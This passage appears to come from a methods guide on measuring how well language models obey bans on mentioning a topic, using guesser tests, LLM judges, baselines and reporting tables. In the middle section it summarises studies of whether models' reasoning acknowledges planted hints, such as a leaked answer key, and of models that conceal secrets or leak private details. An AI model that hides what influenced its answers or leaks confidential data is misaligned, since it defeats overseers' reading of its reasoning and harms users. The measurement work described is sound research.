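An LLM judge already knows the topic, so it can only estimate what a reader would notice. To test this directly, a team needs a person or model (the "guesser") to read the answer without seeing the prompt and try to identify the forbidden topic.

### Naming the topic or choosing between texts

In free guessing, the guesser reads one answer and names the topic. Correct guesses by chance are rare because there are thousands of possible topics, so a correct guess is strong evidence that the answer revealed the topic. A wrong guess is weaker evidence that it didn't, since a guesser who reads D and says "cello" is very close but still scores zero.

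In a two-choice test, the guesser reads two texts, is given a topic, and picks the text that goes with it. Random guessing is right 50% of the time. This test can detect a much fainter signal than asking the guesser to name the topic, because someone who would never name violins after reading D can still see that D fits "violin" better than a story about a plumber does.

Each pair of texts has to appear in both orders, because many models favour whichever text comes first. When Holtzman and West used only one order, DeepSeek V3.2 picked the first story 76% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked it 72% of the time. If the correct story always came first, a DeepSeek guesser that learned nothing from the stories would score about 76%. With both orders, a guesser that always picks the first story scores 50%.

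Holtzman and West also asked about both secrets in each pair. Suppose one story's secret is "violin" and the other's is "invoice". If one story looks more suspicious, the guesser may choose it for both words and will again be right once and wrong once. Each pair therefore produces four trials, and neither habit can move the score away from 50%.

A team can also let the guesser answer "neither", as Gonen and colleagues did with their human annotators. Without that option, a guesser who sees no connection has to pick at random, and the results don't show how often that happened.

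### Seven models with a secret word

Holtzman and West gave each of seven models 15 secret words, one at a time. Five were concrete (umbrella, lighthouse, violin, cactus, telescope), five were abstract (justice, patience, entropy, nostalgia, freedom) and five were meant to be neutral (bracket, Tuesday, copper, margin, invoice). For each word, they told the model to write a story of five to eight paragraphs and not to mention, refer to or hint at the word. No story contained its secret word.

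The same model then acted as the guesser, without seeing the secret. In free guessing, it had up to 20 attempts and could see its earlier wrong guesses. The last column of the table shows results under a stricter instruction to avoid every theme, image and word choice associated with the secret.

| Model | Two-choice score | Secret named, out of 30 trials | Two-choice score under the stricter instruction |
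|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 79.3% | 8 | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 14 | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 13 | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 8 | 26.0% |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 1 | 30.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 0 | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 1 | 8.8% |

Luck can't explain Opus's 14 correct names. When the main five models wrote stories with no secret, the guesser named the test word only once, in a story by Llama 4.

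The two tests rank the models differently. Llama 4 has the highest two-choice score, but its guesser named 8 secrets, compared with 14 for Opus. A story can suggest its secret strongly enough to make the right choice clear in most comparisons without containing the detail needed to identify the exact word.

Some of the stories do contain such details. In Opus's lighthouse story, the old man with the great lens says, "They'll see the light. They always do." In Sonnet's violin story, a woman tightens the strings and draws a rough note from the instrument. The guesser named both words on its first attempt. A judge with a written rule could catch the violin passage without a guesser, because the passage describes the instrument. A guesser is more useful for the lighthouse passage, which describes only what is inside the building.

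Opus's cactus story is less clear. A woman drives for hours through sun-scorched land to a greenhouse full of succulents and desert flowers, and the guesser needed nine attempts. The test is easier than ordinary reading because the guesser gets 20 attempts and is told when each one is wrong, but harder because the guesser must produce the exact word. A team could count only the first guess but accept synonyms, such as "fiddle" for "violin".

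### Jokes, essays and ordinary nouns

Short jokes did not reveal the secret word, and the five main models scored between 46% and 55% on them. These scores don't show that the models kept the secret well, because no guesser can match a word to a joke that would have been the same for any word. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets. For the other four it told a joke about a library, which it also told every time it had no secret.

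Sonnet scored 71.9% and DeepSeek 70.0% on longer jokes of about 450 words, which leave room for a setting and characters. On five-paragraph essays about a topic of the model's choice, only Llama 4 scored well above chance, at 71.4%. Its secrets seem to have affected its choice of subject. For example, when the secret was "violin", it wrote about the enduring power of live music. A team that tests a ban using short, formulaic answers may therefore get a reassuring result that doesn't apply to stories.

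The choice of secret words also matters. Holtzman and West repeated the story test with 15 nouns drawn at random from a frequency list, including "pair", "panel", "absence" and "processing". Llama 4's score fell from 79.3% to 66.4%, Opus's from 78.1% to 62.6%, DeepSeek's from 77.6% to 69.5% and Sonnet's from 70.5% to 60.0%. The word "lighthouse" suggests a setting for a story, but it is hard to say what a story about "processing" would look like. Forbidden topics are probably more like "lighthouse" than like these nouns, because people seldom forbid such vague topics.

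The secrecy instruction lowered the scores of four of the five main models. Those four scored between 97% and 100% when the prompt said only "Your word is" followed by the word. With the instruction to keep the word secret, Llama 4, DeepSeek and Sonnet scored 20 to 27 percentage points lower, and GPT-5.4 scored 57 points lower. Opus scored 78% either way. So for most of these models, a score above 50% means that the instruction had some effect but didn't fully work.

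Putting the secret in the user's message instead of the system prompt raised every model's score, to 93.6% for DeepSeek and 55.5% for GPT-5.4. A team should test a ban where its users or operators will put it.

### Stories that avoid the secret

Under the stricter instruction to avoid all associations, correct free guesses fell from 45 to 2 out of 210.

The two-choice scores, however, fell well below 50% for every model except DeepSeek. A guesser with no information should score 50%, so a score of 25% means that the stories do contain information but the guesser draws the wrong conclusion from it. A model that avoids violins writes a story less related to violins than other stories, so a guesser looking for the violin story picks the other one. Anyone who knows this can reverse the guesser's answers and score 75%.

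Reversing the answers requires knowing the writer's instruction, because without it a reader can't tell whether the writer was drifting towards the secret or steering away from it. Holtzman and West tried to supply this knowledge by telling the guesser to look for conspicuous absences. Opus rose from 25.0% to 59.5% and Grok from 30.3% to 69.8%, but the other four models they tested this way stayed below 50%.

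Under the stricter instruction, Sonnet set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, including those for "violin", "copper" and "entropy". When the secret was "lighthouse", it wrote about a hospital waiting room. A reader with all 15 stories could find the secret by elimination, but a reader with only the hospital story would have no reason to think of lighthouses. This pattern would also produce very low two-choice scores for "lighthouse", since a sensible guesser would pick the story with the lighthouse in it and be wrong.

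Such avoidance complies with the ban, just as E's silent wedding does. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) report a related effect in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, where a model's avoidance of a private number can help an observer recover it. That matters for security, but an answer that reveals something only through statistical traces of avoidance hasn't mentioned it in any ordinary sense.

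### What a two-choice score can show

A score above 50% shows that the secret influenced the writing, but not that the writing mentions it. Suppose a model is equally likely to write about an office or an orchestra, and the word "violin" in its prompt makes the orchestra more likely. A guesser comparing the two stories will get the right answer. But a reader who sees only the orchestra story may find nothing in it that points to violins rather than flutes.

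Nor is 79.3% the share of stories that give the secret away. If a share $s$ of the trials contain an unmistakable clue and the guesser tosses a coin on the rest, its score is

$$s + \frac{1-s}{2} = \frac{1+s}{2}$$

A score of 79.3% would then mean that $s$ is about 59%. But the score could be the same if every story leaned slightly towards its secret word, but never enough to identify it. The score alone can't distinguish these cases, and someone judging whether answers broke a ban would want to fail many in the first case and perhaps none in the second.

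The number of trials also makes the results look more certain than they are. Fifteen stories make 105 pairs, and four trials per pair give 420 trials for each main score. Holtzman and West's significance tests treat these trials as independent, but each story appears in 56 of them, so one unusual story can shift a model's score by several points.

The shifts can be large, as in GPT-5.4's results. Across 28 trials per target word, its guesser was right every time for "entropy" and 86% of the time for "justice", but never for "bracket" and only 4% of the time for "copper". Leaving out "bracket" and "copper" raises GPT-5.4's score from 41.9% to 48%, which is close to chance. Leaving out "entropy" and "justice" as well lowers it to 40%.

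The standard error of a score near 50% is about 2.4 percentage points if all 420 trials are independent, and about 13 points if each story counts as only one independent observation. The right figure is probably in between. Even with the larger error, Llama 4, Opus and DeepSeek score more than two standard errors above chance. Sonnet and Grok do not, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini score well within one standard error of 50%.

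Two further results give some evidence that GPT-5.4 steers its stories away from its secret words. It scored 41.0% with randomly drawn nouns and 32.6% with words it had chosen itself. All three results are below 50%, but a few stories could account for much of each one. More stories per word would settle the question better than more comparisons of the same stories.

Scores also depend on who is guessing. DeepSeek's stories scored 77.6% when DeepSeek read them and 86.7% when Opus did. Sonnet's scored 70.5% with Sonnet as the guesser, 66.2% with Opus and 56.7% with DeepSeek, so a team using DeepSeek to test Sonnet might overestimate how well Sonnet keeps secrets. Fairoze and colleagues found that a model trained to read Opus 4.6's output was far better than a general LLM judge at telling whether a personal fact had been in the prompt. If one guesser fails, another may still succeed.

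These guessers also had help that ordinary readers don't get. Their instructions said that the writers had secret words and told them to "look for the subtle fingerprint of concealment." Most people who read a story about an old man and a lens aren't looking for a concealed word. They may well think of a lighthouse anyway, but they are less likely to connect a story about an angry man smashing furniture with "patience".

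Finally, all the guessers were models. Holtzman and West say they can informally tell some of the stories apart, but they leave a formal test with people for future work. The Taboo study found that people could identify many words that its models couldn't, so results from model guessers may understate what people would notice, or may overstate it if the models pick up patterns that no person would.

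### Guessing from a short list

Guessing is much easier when the reader knows the possible topics. Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu (2025), in *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?*, had models play the party game The Chameleon. All players see the same 16 words, and everyone except the chameleon knows which one is the secret. Each player says one word related to the secret, and then they vote on who the chameleon is. A chameleon who is caught can still win by guessing the secret.

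In 100 four-player games between copies of GPT-5, the players caught the chameleon 64 times, and it then guessed the secret every time. The other players would have done better by giving uninformative clues and all voting for the first player. They would then catch the chameleon in a quarter of games, and it would guess wrong 15 times out of 16, so they would win about 23% of games instead of none.

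In games between copies of GPT-4.1, the chameleon guessed correctly about 85% of the time from the first clue alone, compared with 6% by chance. Seeing all the clues raised this to about 95%. The other players had a reason to give informative clues, since they needed to show one another that they knew the secret. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well models obey a ban, but they show that a guesser needs little text when there are only 16 candidates.

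Karabag and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every possible guesser. Let $K$ be the number of candidates and $n$ the number of independent clues. Let $\alpha$ be the largest difference between the clues that any two secrets tend to produce, measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Then

$$P(\text{correct guess}) \le \frac{1}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\sqrt{n\alpha}$$

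With 16 candidates, one clue and an $\alpha$ of 0.04, a reader's chance of guessing the topic is at most $1/16 + 15/16 \times 0.2$, or 25%. If $\alpha$ is zero, no reader can do better than 1 in 16, even if they know the writer's strategy.

A model that obeys its bans can't reduce $\alpha$ to zero. Its stories may contain cellos but not violins under a violin ban, and the reverse under a cello ban. With enough stories, a guesser could tell the bans apart even if the model never hinted at anything. No model can therefore satisfy a rule that forbids every detectable trace.

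Guessing tests for secrets predate these studies. In *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?*, Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues (2023) wrote 270 scenarios with GPT-4's help. In each, one person confides in a friend, who later talks to somebody who might benefit from hearing the secret. The tested model wrote what the friend should say. A program then searched the reply for the confider's name, and a smaller model that saw only the reply had to identify who was connected with the secret.

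The researchers counted a scenario as a leak if any of ten replies revealed the secret. The name search found leaks in 22% of scenarios for GPT-4 and 93% for ChatGPT, while the guessing model found them in 20% and 89%. The guessing model's rate was lower than the name search's for all six models tested. Some replies may have used the name without connecting it to the secret, and the guessing model may have missed other leaks.

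Neither method would work for a reply such as "somebody in our class who missed most of last term". It contains no name to find, and a guesser with no information about the class can't supply one, though a classmate could. The guesser needs the same background knowledge as the person the model is keeping the secret from, and here it lacked that knowledge.

Lucky guesses are a further problem when the list is short. Al Ameen (2026), in *Reading Is Not Leaking*, separates them from real leaks with a formula that also fits bans:

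$$\text{share of correct guesses} = L \times R + G$$

$L$ is the share of texts that support the answer, $R$ is the share of those texts that the reader gets right, and $G$ is the share of all texts on which the reader guesses correctly without support. If 30% of a model's stories give their topics away and a reader recognizes 80% of those topics, the reader recognizes the topic in 24% of all stories. Choosing at random from 15 topics for the remaining 70% adds almost 5 percentage points, for a total of about 29%.

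Lucky guesses can add far more to a score. In a test on 16 invented firms, Al Ameen found that always giving the most common answer, without reading anything, got 479 of 1,842 questions right. Al Ameen's own system got 512 right, but 465 of those were also guesses of the most common answer. If every story in a test was written under a ban on mentioning violins, a guesser who always says "violin" scores 100%, so the team needs stories written under several different bans and some written under none.

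### A criterion for giving the topic away

The inferential definition requires a reader, a list of candidate topics and a threshold. To judge a single answer, a team also needs a baseline. The team gets it by recording how often readers pick the forbidden topic from the list after reading control stories, written for the same request but without the topic in the prompt.

For violins, an answer could count as giving the topic away if more than half of adults who have never played the violin pick "violin" from the list, and that share is at least 25 percentage points above the baseline. The one-half threshold is the same one that made the probability measure workable. The 25-point margin keeps a popular guess from counting as a leak. Both numbers are judgment calls, and the team should fix them before it sees any results.

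The table applies this criterion to C, D and E with two lists. The percentages are invented, and the readers don't know there was a ban.

| Text | Picks "violin" from 15 possible presents, only one of them musical | Picks "violin" from 15 orchestral instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline stories | 7% | 20% |
| C (the polished wooden thing) | 95% | 75% |
| D (rosin in the orchestra) | 85% | 30% |
| E (the silent wedding) | 8% | 20% |

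Readers can guess the topic from C with either list. Some will choose the viola if it is listed, but most people think of the violin first. That preference for the violin is also why the baseline for the instruments is 20% instead of 1 in 15.

D gives the topic away only when readers choose from the list of presents. They don't need to know about rosin, because the word "orchestra" is enough to rule out the bicycle and the puppy. With the list of instruments, D is only 10 points above the baseline. The list of presents is the right one if a child knows that she is getting one of those 15 presents, and in that case D spoils the surprise. If a user has only asked for no hints about violins, the list should include the cello and the viola, because otherwise any story about music would break the ban.

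E passes with both lists. Even if the readers knew the writer was avoiding something, "violin" would have a probability of only 22% with the list of presents, assuming as before that a ban on something musical makes a silent wedding four times as likely.

The baseline also separates clues in the answer from clues in the request. Suppose the user asks for a story set in an orchestra, and 35% of readers pick "violin" from the list of instruments after reading baseline stories that contain no violins. If 40% pick it after reading D, D has added only 5 percentage points. The other 35 come from the setting, which the user chose.

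Each reader should judge only one story per ban, because a reader who has learned that the answer was "violin" will look for violins in the next story. Twenty readers are enough for an answer like C but not for one near the threshold, because if 10 of 20 pick "violin", the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 70%. A team with thousands of answers will have to use models as guessers, but it can give a sample of the stories to people and check whether the models pick "violin" about as often as people do. If a model picks it far more often, the team should rely on the people, unless the ban is meant to keep the secret from models too.

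## Comparing the methods and reporting a rate

Different methods often give different compliance rates for the same answers. Some of the difference comes from mistakes, such as an LLM judge missing a description of the topic. The rest comes from the methods defining "mentioning" differently, and would remain even if every method worked perfectly.

### Two hundred stories and four rates

In an invented example, two models each write 200 stories under the violin ban, and people label all of them correctly. Four of Model 1's stories contain the word "violin". Another 10 contain only a related form or a synonym, 26 only describe the instrument, and 40 never refer to it but would let a reader guess it.

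| What counts as a mention | Model 1: violations | Model 1: compliance | Model 2: violations | Model 2: compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word itself | 4 | 98% | 12 | 94% |
| Related forms and synonyms as well | 14 | 93% | 16 | 92% |
| Descriptions as well | 40 | 80% | 20 | 90% |
| Anything that lets a reader guess | 80 | 60% | 30 | 85% |

Model 1 does better than Model 2 if only words count as mentions, but much worse if descriptions count too. A company could truthfully claim 98% for Model 1 while a critic truthfully claimed 60%. The gap can be as wide in real tests. All the stories in Holtzman and West's study pass a word search, yet the guesser named the secret word in nearly half of its trials on the stories by Claude Opus 4.6.

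The 95% confidence interval for Model 1's rate of 80% runs from about 74% to 85%, which excludes the other three rates in its column. The interval accounts for sampling error but not for the choice of definition, so collecting more stories wouldn't resolve the differences between the rates.

Two real methods can each flag stories that the other passes, unlike the definitions in the table, where every story that breaks the ban under one definition also breaks it under the next. Answer F, for example, fails a word search but passes the violin rule, which exempts polite notes. Suppose that 6 of the 120 stories in which Model 1 gave nothing away come with such a note. A search of the whole response then flags 10 responses, for a rate of 95%. Under the violin rule, 6 of those flags are false alarms, and the search misses 36 violations. The search's rate is 15 points above the rule's 80%, but the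 two methods disagree about 42 stories, or 21%.

Other methods also overlap only partly. Embeddings may flag D and pass C, while a good LLM judge flags C and passes D. A team therefore can't assume that the method with the lower compliance rate flagged everything the other one did.

### Three classifiers and 10,276 reasoning texts

The closest comparison is in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, which studies hints given to models rather than banned topics. Twelve models answered 498 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the hinted answer. Three classifiers then checked whether the model's written reasoning acknowledged the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), a companion paper, prints the search patterns and the judges' prompt.

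The first classifier used regular expressions to search for patterns such as "professor" followed by "said" or "suggests", and found acknowledgements in 74.4% of the texts. The second, called the pipeline, accepted every text that matched a pattern and sent the rest to a panel of three LLM judges, which decided by majority. It found acknowledgements in 82.6% of the texts. The third used only Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to judge every text, and found them in 69.7%.

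The panel and Sonnet had the same prompt, which required the hint to be "load-bearing", meaning that the reasoning had to depend on the hint and not merely mention it. Suppose a model notes that a professor suggested B, works through the chemistry and also arrives at B. The search accepts this text because it mentions the professor. The pipeline also accepts it, because a text that matches a pattern never goes to the panel and is judged only by the search's looser definition. Sonnet rejects it because the model seems to have found its own reasons.

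The 74.4% figure is uncertain. It fits the paper's rates for the individual models, but the paper's rates for the five kinds of hint average about 82% when weighted by the number of texts. The panel added 8 points to the search if 74.4% is right, but less than one point if 82% is right.

The overall rates hide large differences between kinds of hint:

| What the hint claimed to report | Pipeline | Sonnet | Only the pipeline accepts | Only Sonnet accepts | Kappa |
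|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion (2,034 texts) | 97.3% | 53.9% | 883 | 2 | 0.06 |
| The model's own earlier answer (650) | 68.6% | 35.5% | 267 | 52 | 0.11 |
| An answer key in the metadata (1,531) | 60.4% | 69.9% | 151 | 297 | 0.36 |
| The answer that the grading system expects (2,829) | 80.6% | 77.7% | 313 | 230 | 0.42 |
| An answer key obtained without permission (3,232) | 88.4% | 79.4% | 432 | 141 | 0.35 |

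The paper calls the professor's opinion a sycophancy hint, because it tests whether the model defers to an authority. For these hints, both classifiers accepted 1,095 texts and both rejected 54, so they agreed on 1,149 of 2,034, or 56.5%. Given how often each one accepts a text, chance alone would produce 53.7% agreement. Cohen's kappa is therefore

$$\kappa=\frac{0.565-0.537}{1-0.537}\approx 0.06$$

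The pipeline accepted all but two of the 1,097 texts that Sonnet accepted, so the two judges weren't labelling almost at random, even though a kappa this low usually suggests that. Their acceptance rates are so far apart that kappa couldn't have exceeded about 0.064 even if the pipeline had accepted those two texts. For this kind of hint, almost every text that meets the stricter definition also meets the looser one, because reasoning that depends on a professor's opinion nearly always mentions the professor.

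For the grading hints, by contrast, the two rates are only 2.9 points apart (80.6% and 77.7%), but the classifiers disagree about 543 texts, or 19%. The rates are close because most of these disagreements cancel out. A reader who saw only the rates would think the choice of classifier hardly mattered.

### Changes in ranking

The choice of classifier also changed which models looked best. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the pipeline, with 98.9%, but seventh under Sonnet, with 68.3%. AI2's OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.67, where 1 would mean the same order. With only 12 models, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.16 to 0.90. *Lie to Me* nevertheless describes the relative rankings as stable, which is true of the model at the bottom but not of Qwen3.5-27B.

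Qwen3.5-27B lost its lead mainly on texts where the hint was the professor's opinion. Sonnet accepted only 24.2% of those texts, compared with 96.4% of the model's texts with a grading hint. The model's overall rate therefore depends on how many texts of each kind the sample contains. Young also gives averages that weight the five kinds of hint equally. With the same judge and labels, Qwen3.5-27B then ranks third instead of seventh, while DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale stays first but falls from 89.9% to 74.6%. A team that tests bans on several topics has the same choice between weighting every answer equally and weighting every topic equally.

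Which part of the response a classifier reads can matter even more. In a rougher analysis, Young searched for keywords such as "professor" in the models' reasoning and, separately, in their final answers. On average, the search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the rates were 93% and 0%. A ban raises the same issue, because a model may name violins in its reasoning while working out how to keep them out of the story.

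### Separating the definition from the judge

These results don't carry over directly to bans. The researcher wanted the models to acknowledge the hints, whereas a user who bans a topic wants no mention of it. Mentions that a search misses therefore make a model look less open about the hints than it is, but more obedient to a ban.

A more serious limit is that the classifiers used partly different definitions, and nobody labelled the texts by hand. The gap between 82.6% and 69.7% therefore combines differences in definition with classification errors, which the counts only partly separate. In 722 of the 2,768 disagreements, Sonnet accepted a text that the pipeline rejected. Different definitions can't explain these cases, because the pipeline rejects a text only after the panel has judged it, and the panel had the same prompt as Sonnet. Either the judges applied the definition differently,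 or they were given different amounts of text, since the panel received up to 4,000 characters and Sonnet up to 8,000. The other 2,046 disagreements could come from different definitions or from errors.

Reference labels under both definitions allow a full separation. Take Model 1 again, and suppose that an LLM judge applies the violin rule to its 200 stories. The judge catches 31 of the 40 violations and raises 3 false alarms, so it reports a compliance rate of 83%. The word search reported 95%. People's labels give 98% if only the word in the story counts and 80% under the violin rule. The 12-point gap between the search and the judge then breaks down exactly:

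$$95-83=(95-98)+(98-80)+(80-83)$$

The middle term is the effect of the definition, 18 points. The first and last terms are the errors of the search and the judge, which here offset 6 of those 18 points.

If a team can't produce two full sets of labels, it can hold the judge fixed and vary the definition, then hold the definition fixed and vary the judge. Rodrigues (2026) did both in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*. Three AI agents planned a trip together, and one of them had the wrong destination in its instructions. When the agents could read everything the others wrote, an LLM judge flagged many more statements as false, and an earlier version of the study concluded that the error was spreading. But the judge flagged any statement that conflicted with the facts, including statements that reported the error. For example, it would flag a planner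 who wrote that the booking record listed Lisbon although the task specified Barcelona, a sentence that, like the note in F, has a good reason to contain the wrong word.

To find out how much this mattered, Rodrigues had three LLM judges label six facts in each of 1,832 outputs. The labels recorded whether the output asserted a wrong claim, attributed the wrong claim to another source, asserted the right claim, or left the fact out. A program could then apply two definitions of error to the same labels. Sharing all the messages raised the error rate by 20 percentage points when attributed claims counted as errors, but lowered it by 2 points when only the output's own assertions counted, a change that chance could explain. Rodrigues withdrew the earlier conclusion.

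Changing the judges had a smaller effect than changing the definition. Of twelve combinations of Claude models and prompts, one showed a 2.5-point increase in asserted errors. In a new set of trials with two Claude judges, the asserted error rate fell by 5 points when an error counted only if both judges found it, and rose by 1.6 points when one judge was enough. So changing the definition moved the result by about 22 points and changing the judges moved it by about 7, though on different trials. People haven't yet checked the labels, and the main result is based on only ten trials with full sharing.

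Agreement between judges can't replace that check. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that a valid judge must keep its verdict when an edit doesn't affect what is being judged, and must change it when a small edit does. Judges that scored 0.945 on the first test scored only 0.319 on the second. A team can write such pairs for violins. Under the semantic rule, replacing "violin" with "fiddle" shouldn't change the verdict, but replacing "chin" with "lips" in "She raised the instrument to her chin" should change it from a violation to compliant.

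### Surface and semantic scores for sanitised text

Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) also gave the same texts a surface score and a semantic one in their privacy study, *A False Sense of Privacy*. They used several methods to sanitise patient profiles from medical exam questions, which means removing whatever could identify the patients. They then imagined an attacker who knows three facts about a patient, looks for the matching profile and learns whatever it still contains.

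The surface score uses ROUGE-L, which measures how much two texts share the same words in the same order. For the semantic score, a language model checks which original claims the sanitised profile still supports. Both scores run from 0 (no protection) to 1 (full protection). In the middle column below, the score is still ROUGE-L, but the attacker has a better way to find the matching profile.

| Treatment of the profiles | Surface score | Surface score, better matching | Semantic score |
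|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Microsoft's Azure tool, which blanks out identifying details | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o sanitises and then paraphrases | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o guesses personal attributes and edits them out | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| A smaller model makes personal details vaguer | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.55 |

Paraphrasing ranks first of the four treatments on the surface score but third on the semantic score. It changes the wording but keeps many of the facts, much as C does with the violin. On the second dataset, which contains conversations with a chatbot, it ranks first on the surface score and second on the semantic score.

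The first row, which gives the scores for untouched text, matters as much as the ranking. Untouched text scores 0.71, so Azure's 0.73 represents little added protection. The semantic score also needs this baseline. The researchers read Azure's 0.26 as meaning that 74% of the information was still available, but by the same reading only 85% was available in the untouched profiles, so the tool removed about 11 percentage points.

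The gap between the surface and semantic scores comes partly from how the attacker finds the right profile, as well as from the definition of a leak. In the first column, the attacker matches profiles by shared wording, which works badly because the researchers had paraphrased the attacker's three facts. Better matching alone lowers Azure's score from 0.73 to 0.34, which is most of the drop to 0.26. For the paraphrased profiles, it accounts for only about a third of the drop. The "surface" score reflects both the matching method and the definition, so a reader who saw only the first and last columns would attribute the whole gap to the definition.

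Xin and colleagues also replaced the model that did the semantic scoring, the small Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-4o. None of the six scores they compared moved by more than 0.08, though the test wasn't perfectly controlled because GPT-4o worked from a new selection of facts. In a separate check, three of the researchers rated 580 claims by hand. Llama's scores correlated with their ratings at more than 0.9, compared with about 0.81 for ROUGE. Shared wording is therefore a fair guide to shared meaning in many cases, but it fails when somebody has deliberately changed the words, as a ban on a topic encourages a model to do.

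### Comparing answers with and without the ban

A compliance rate needs a baseline for the same reason that the sanitised text did. Suppose Model 1 writes another 200 stories for the same requests without the ban, and 130 of them don't mention violins under the rule. The baseline is then 65%. The ban raised the rate to 80%, so the number of stories mentioning violins fell from 70 to 40, a drop of less than half.

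The team also has to check its judge on both sets of stories. With the ban, the judge flagged 34 of 200. If it catches the same share of violations and raises false alarms at the same rate without the ban, it will flag about 57. The ban's apparent effect is then 11 percentage points instead of 15, although the judge is equally accurate on both sets. The reason is that the stories written without the ban contain more violations for it to miss. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives the general formula:

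$$\text{error in the measured difference}=b_1-b_2,\qquad b=\frac{\text{false alarms}-\text{misses}}{\text{answers}}$$

The judge's errors do no harm to the comparison only if $b$ is the same in both sets.

The judge often isn't equally accurate either. Crayton asked six models about cities, films and scientists that don't exist and followed up with various prompts. An automatic scorer labelled whether each reply made an unsupported claim. Across all the prompts, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.916 out of 1. But its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another. These two rates come from just 38 and 21 replies, and the differences in false-alarm rate between prompts weren't statistically significant.

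A larger test on matched questions gave clearer evidence. One follow-up told the model that it surely knew the answer, and another asked it to reconsider. According to the automatic scorer, the confident message raised unsupported claims by 9.3 percentage points. According to the LLM that supplied Crayton's reference labels, the increase was 2.3 points, which chance could explain. People supplied neither set of labels, so the test shows that the scorers differ but not which one is right. A test of a ban should therefore run the same requests with and without the ban, have people label a sample of both sets of replies, and calculate the effect from those labels as well as from the judge's. The standard correction for a judge's errors is not a substitute for this when samples are small. When Crayton applied it using 48 labelled replies per prompt, the corrected difference between two prompts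 could have been anywhere from −15 to +20 points.

### A reporting template

The table shows how a team could report Model 1's results. All the entries are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Ban and rule | "Don't mention violins", in the user's message. The 11-line violin rule, printed in full. The user gave no reason, so the team chose the semantic reading. |
| Answers | 200 stories from one named version of the model, one for each request. Every story counts equally. Reasoning is not included. |
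| Compliance under three definitions | Word in the story: 98%. Violin rule: 80% (95% interval 74% to 85%). Readers can guess the topic from a list of 15: 60%. |
| Disagreements between the word search and the rule | Both flag 4. Only the search flags 6, all polite notes. Only the rule flags 36, of which 10 are related forms or synonyms and 26 are descriptions. Neither flags 154. |
| Agreement with the reference labels | Two people labelled every story, with a kappa of 0.80 before discussion. The LLM judge caught 31 of 40 violations and raised 3 false alarms on 160 compliant stories. |
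| Baseline without the ban | 65% under the violin rule, for the same 200 requests. |
| Near-violations | The texts of C, D and F, with the label and the line of the rule for each. |

The examples may be the most useful entry, because a reader who disagrees with the rule can see at once what it lets through. That reader can then use the disagreements to work out a different rate. For instance, someone who wants to count polite notes can add 6 violations to the rule's 40 and get 77%.

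The team should choose the definition for its main rate before it sees the results. Otherwise it can pick whichever definition favours its model. The rates under the other definitions show how much that choice matters. A range such as "60% to 98%" isn't enough, because readers can't tell which definition produced which rate.

The entry on how the team counted answers is easy to overlook. *PrivDrift* (Maldonado Romero, 2026) tested whether models would repeat a private detail from earlier in a conversation. Each model was given each of 1,000 conversations three times, with a different request for the detail at the end each time. GPT-OSS-120B leaked the detail in 37.6% of its replies, and at least once in 47.7% of conversations. Both figures are correct, so a reader needs to know which one a report uses before comparing it with another report.

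### When one number is enough

A single rate is enough when the purpose of the ban determines what counts as a mention and the method measures that well. For the teacher who is tired of the word "violin", the rate from a word search is enough as long as the search covers the forms on the teacher's list.

A text search is also nearly enough when a topic is seldom described in other words, as with the phone numbers, email addresses, credit card numbers and US Social Security numbers in *PrivDrift*. Maldonado Romero first searched the replies for the detail itself, ignoring differences such as spaces in a phone number, and then had an LLM judge look for partial leaks and hints in the remaining replies. The judge raised the share of leaking conversations by at most 1.1 percentage points for any of the three models. But even here, a single rate omits large differences between types of detail.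 GPT-OSS-120B leaked email addresses in 78% of replies and Social Security numbers in 0.1%.

A developer who only wants to know whether a habit is getting worse can also track one number, as OpenAI did with mentions of goblins. The developer must keep the method, the kinds of request and the part of the response that the program reads the same from month to month. The developer should still read some answers occasionally, since a model that has stopped writing "goblin" may have started describing goblins without using the word.
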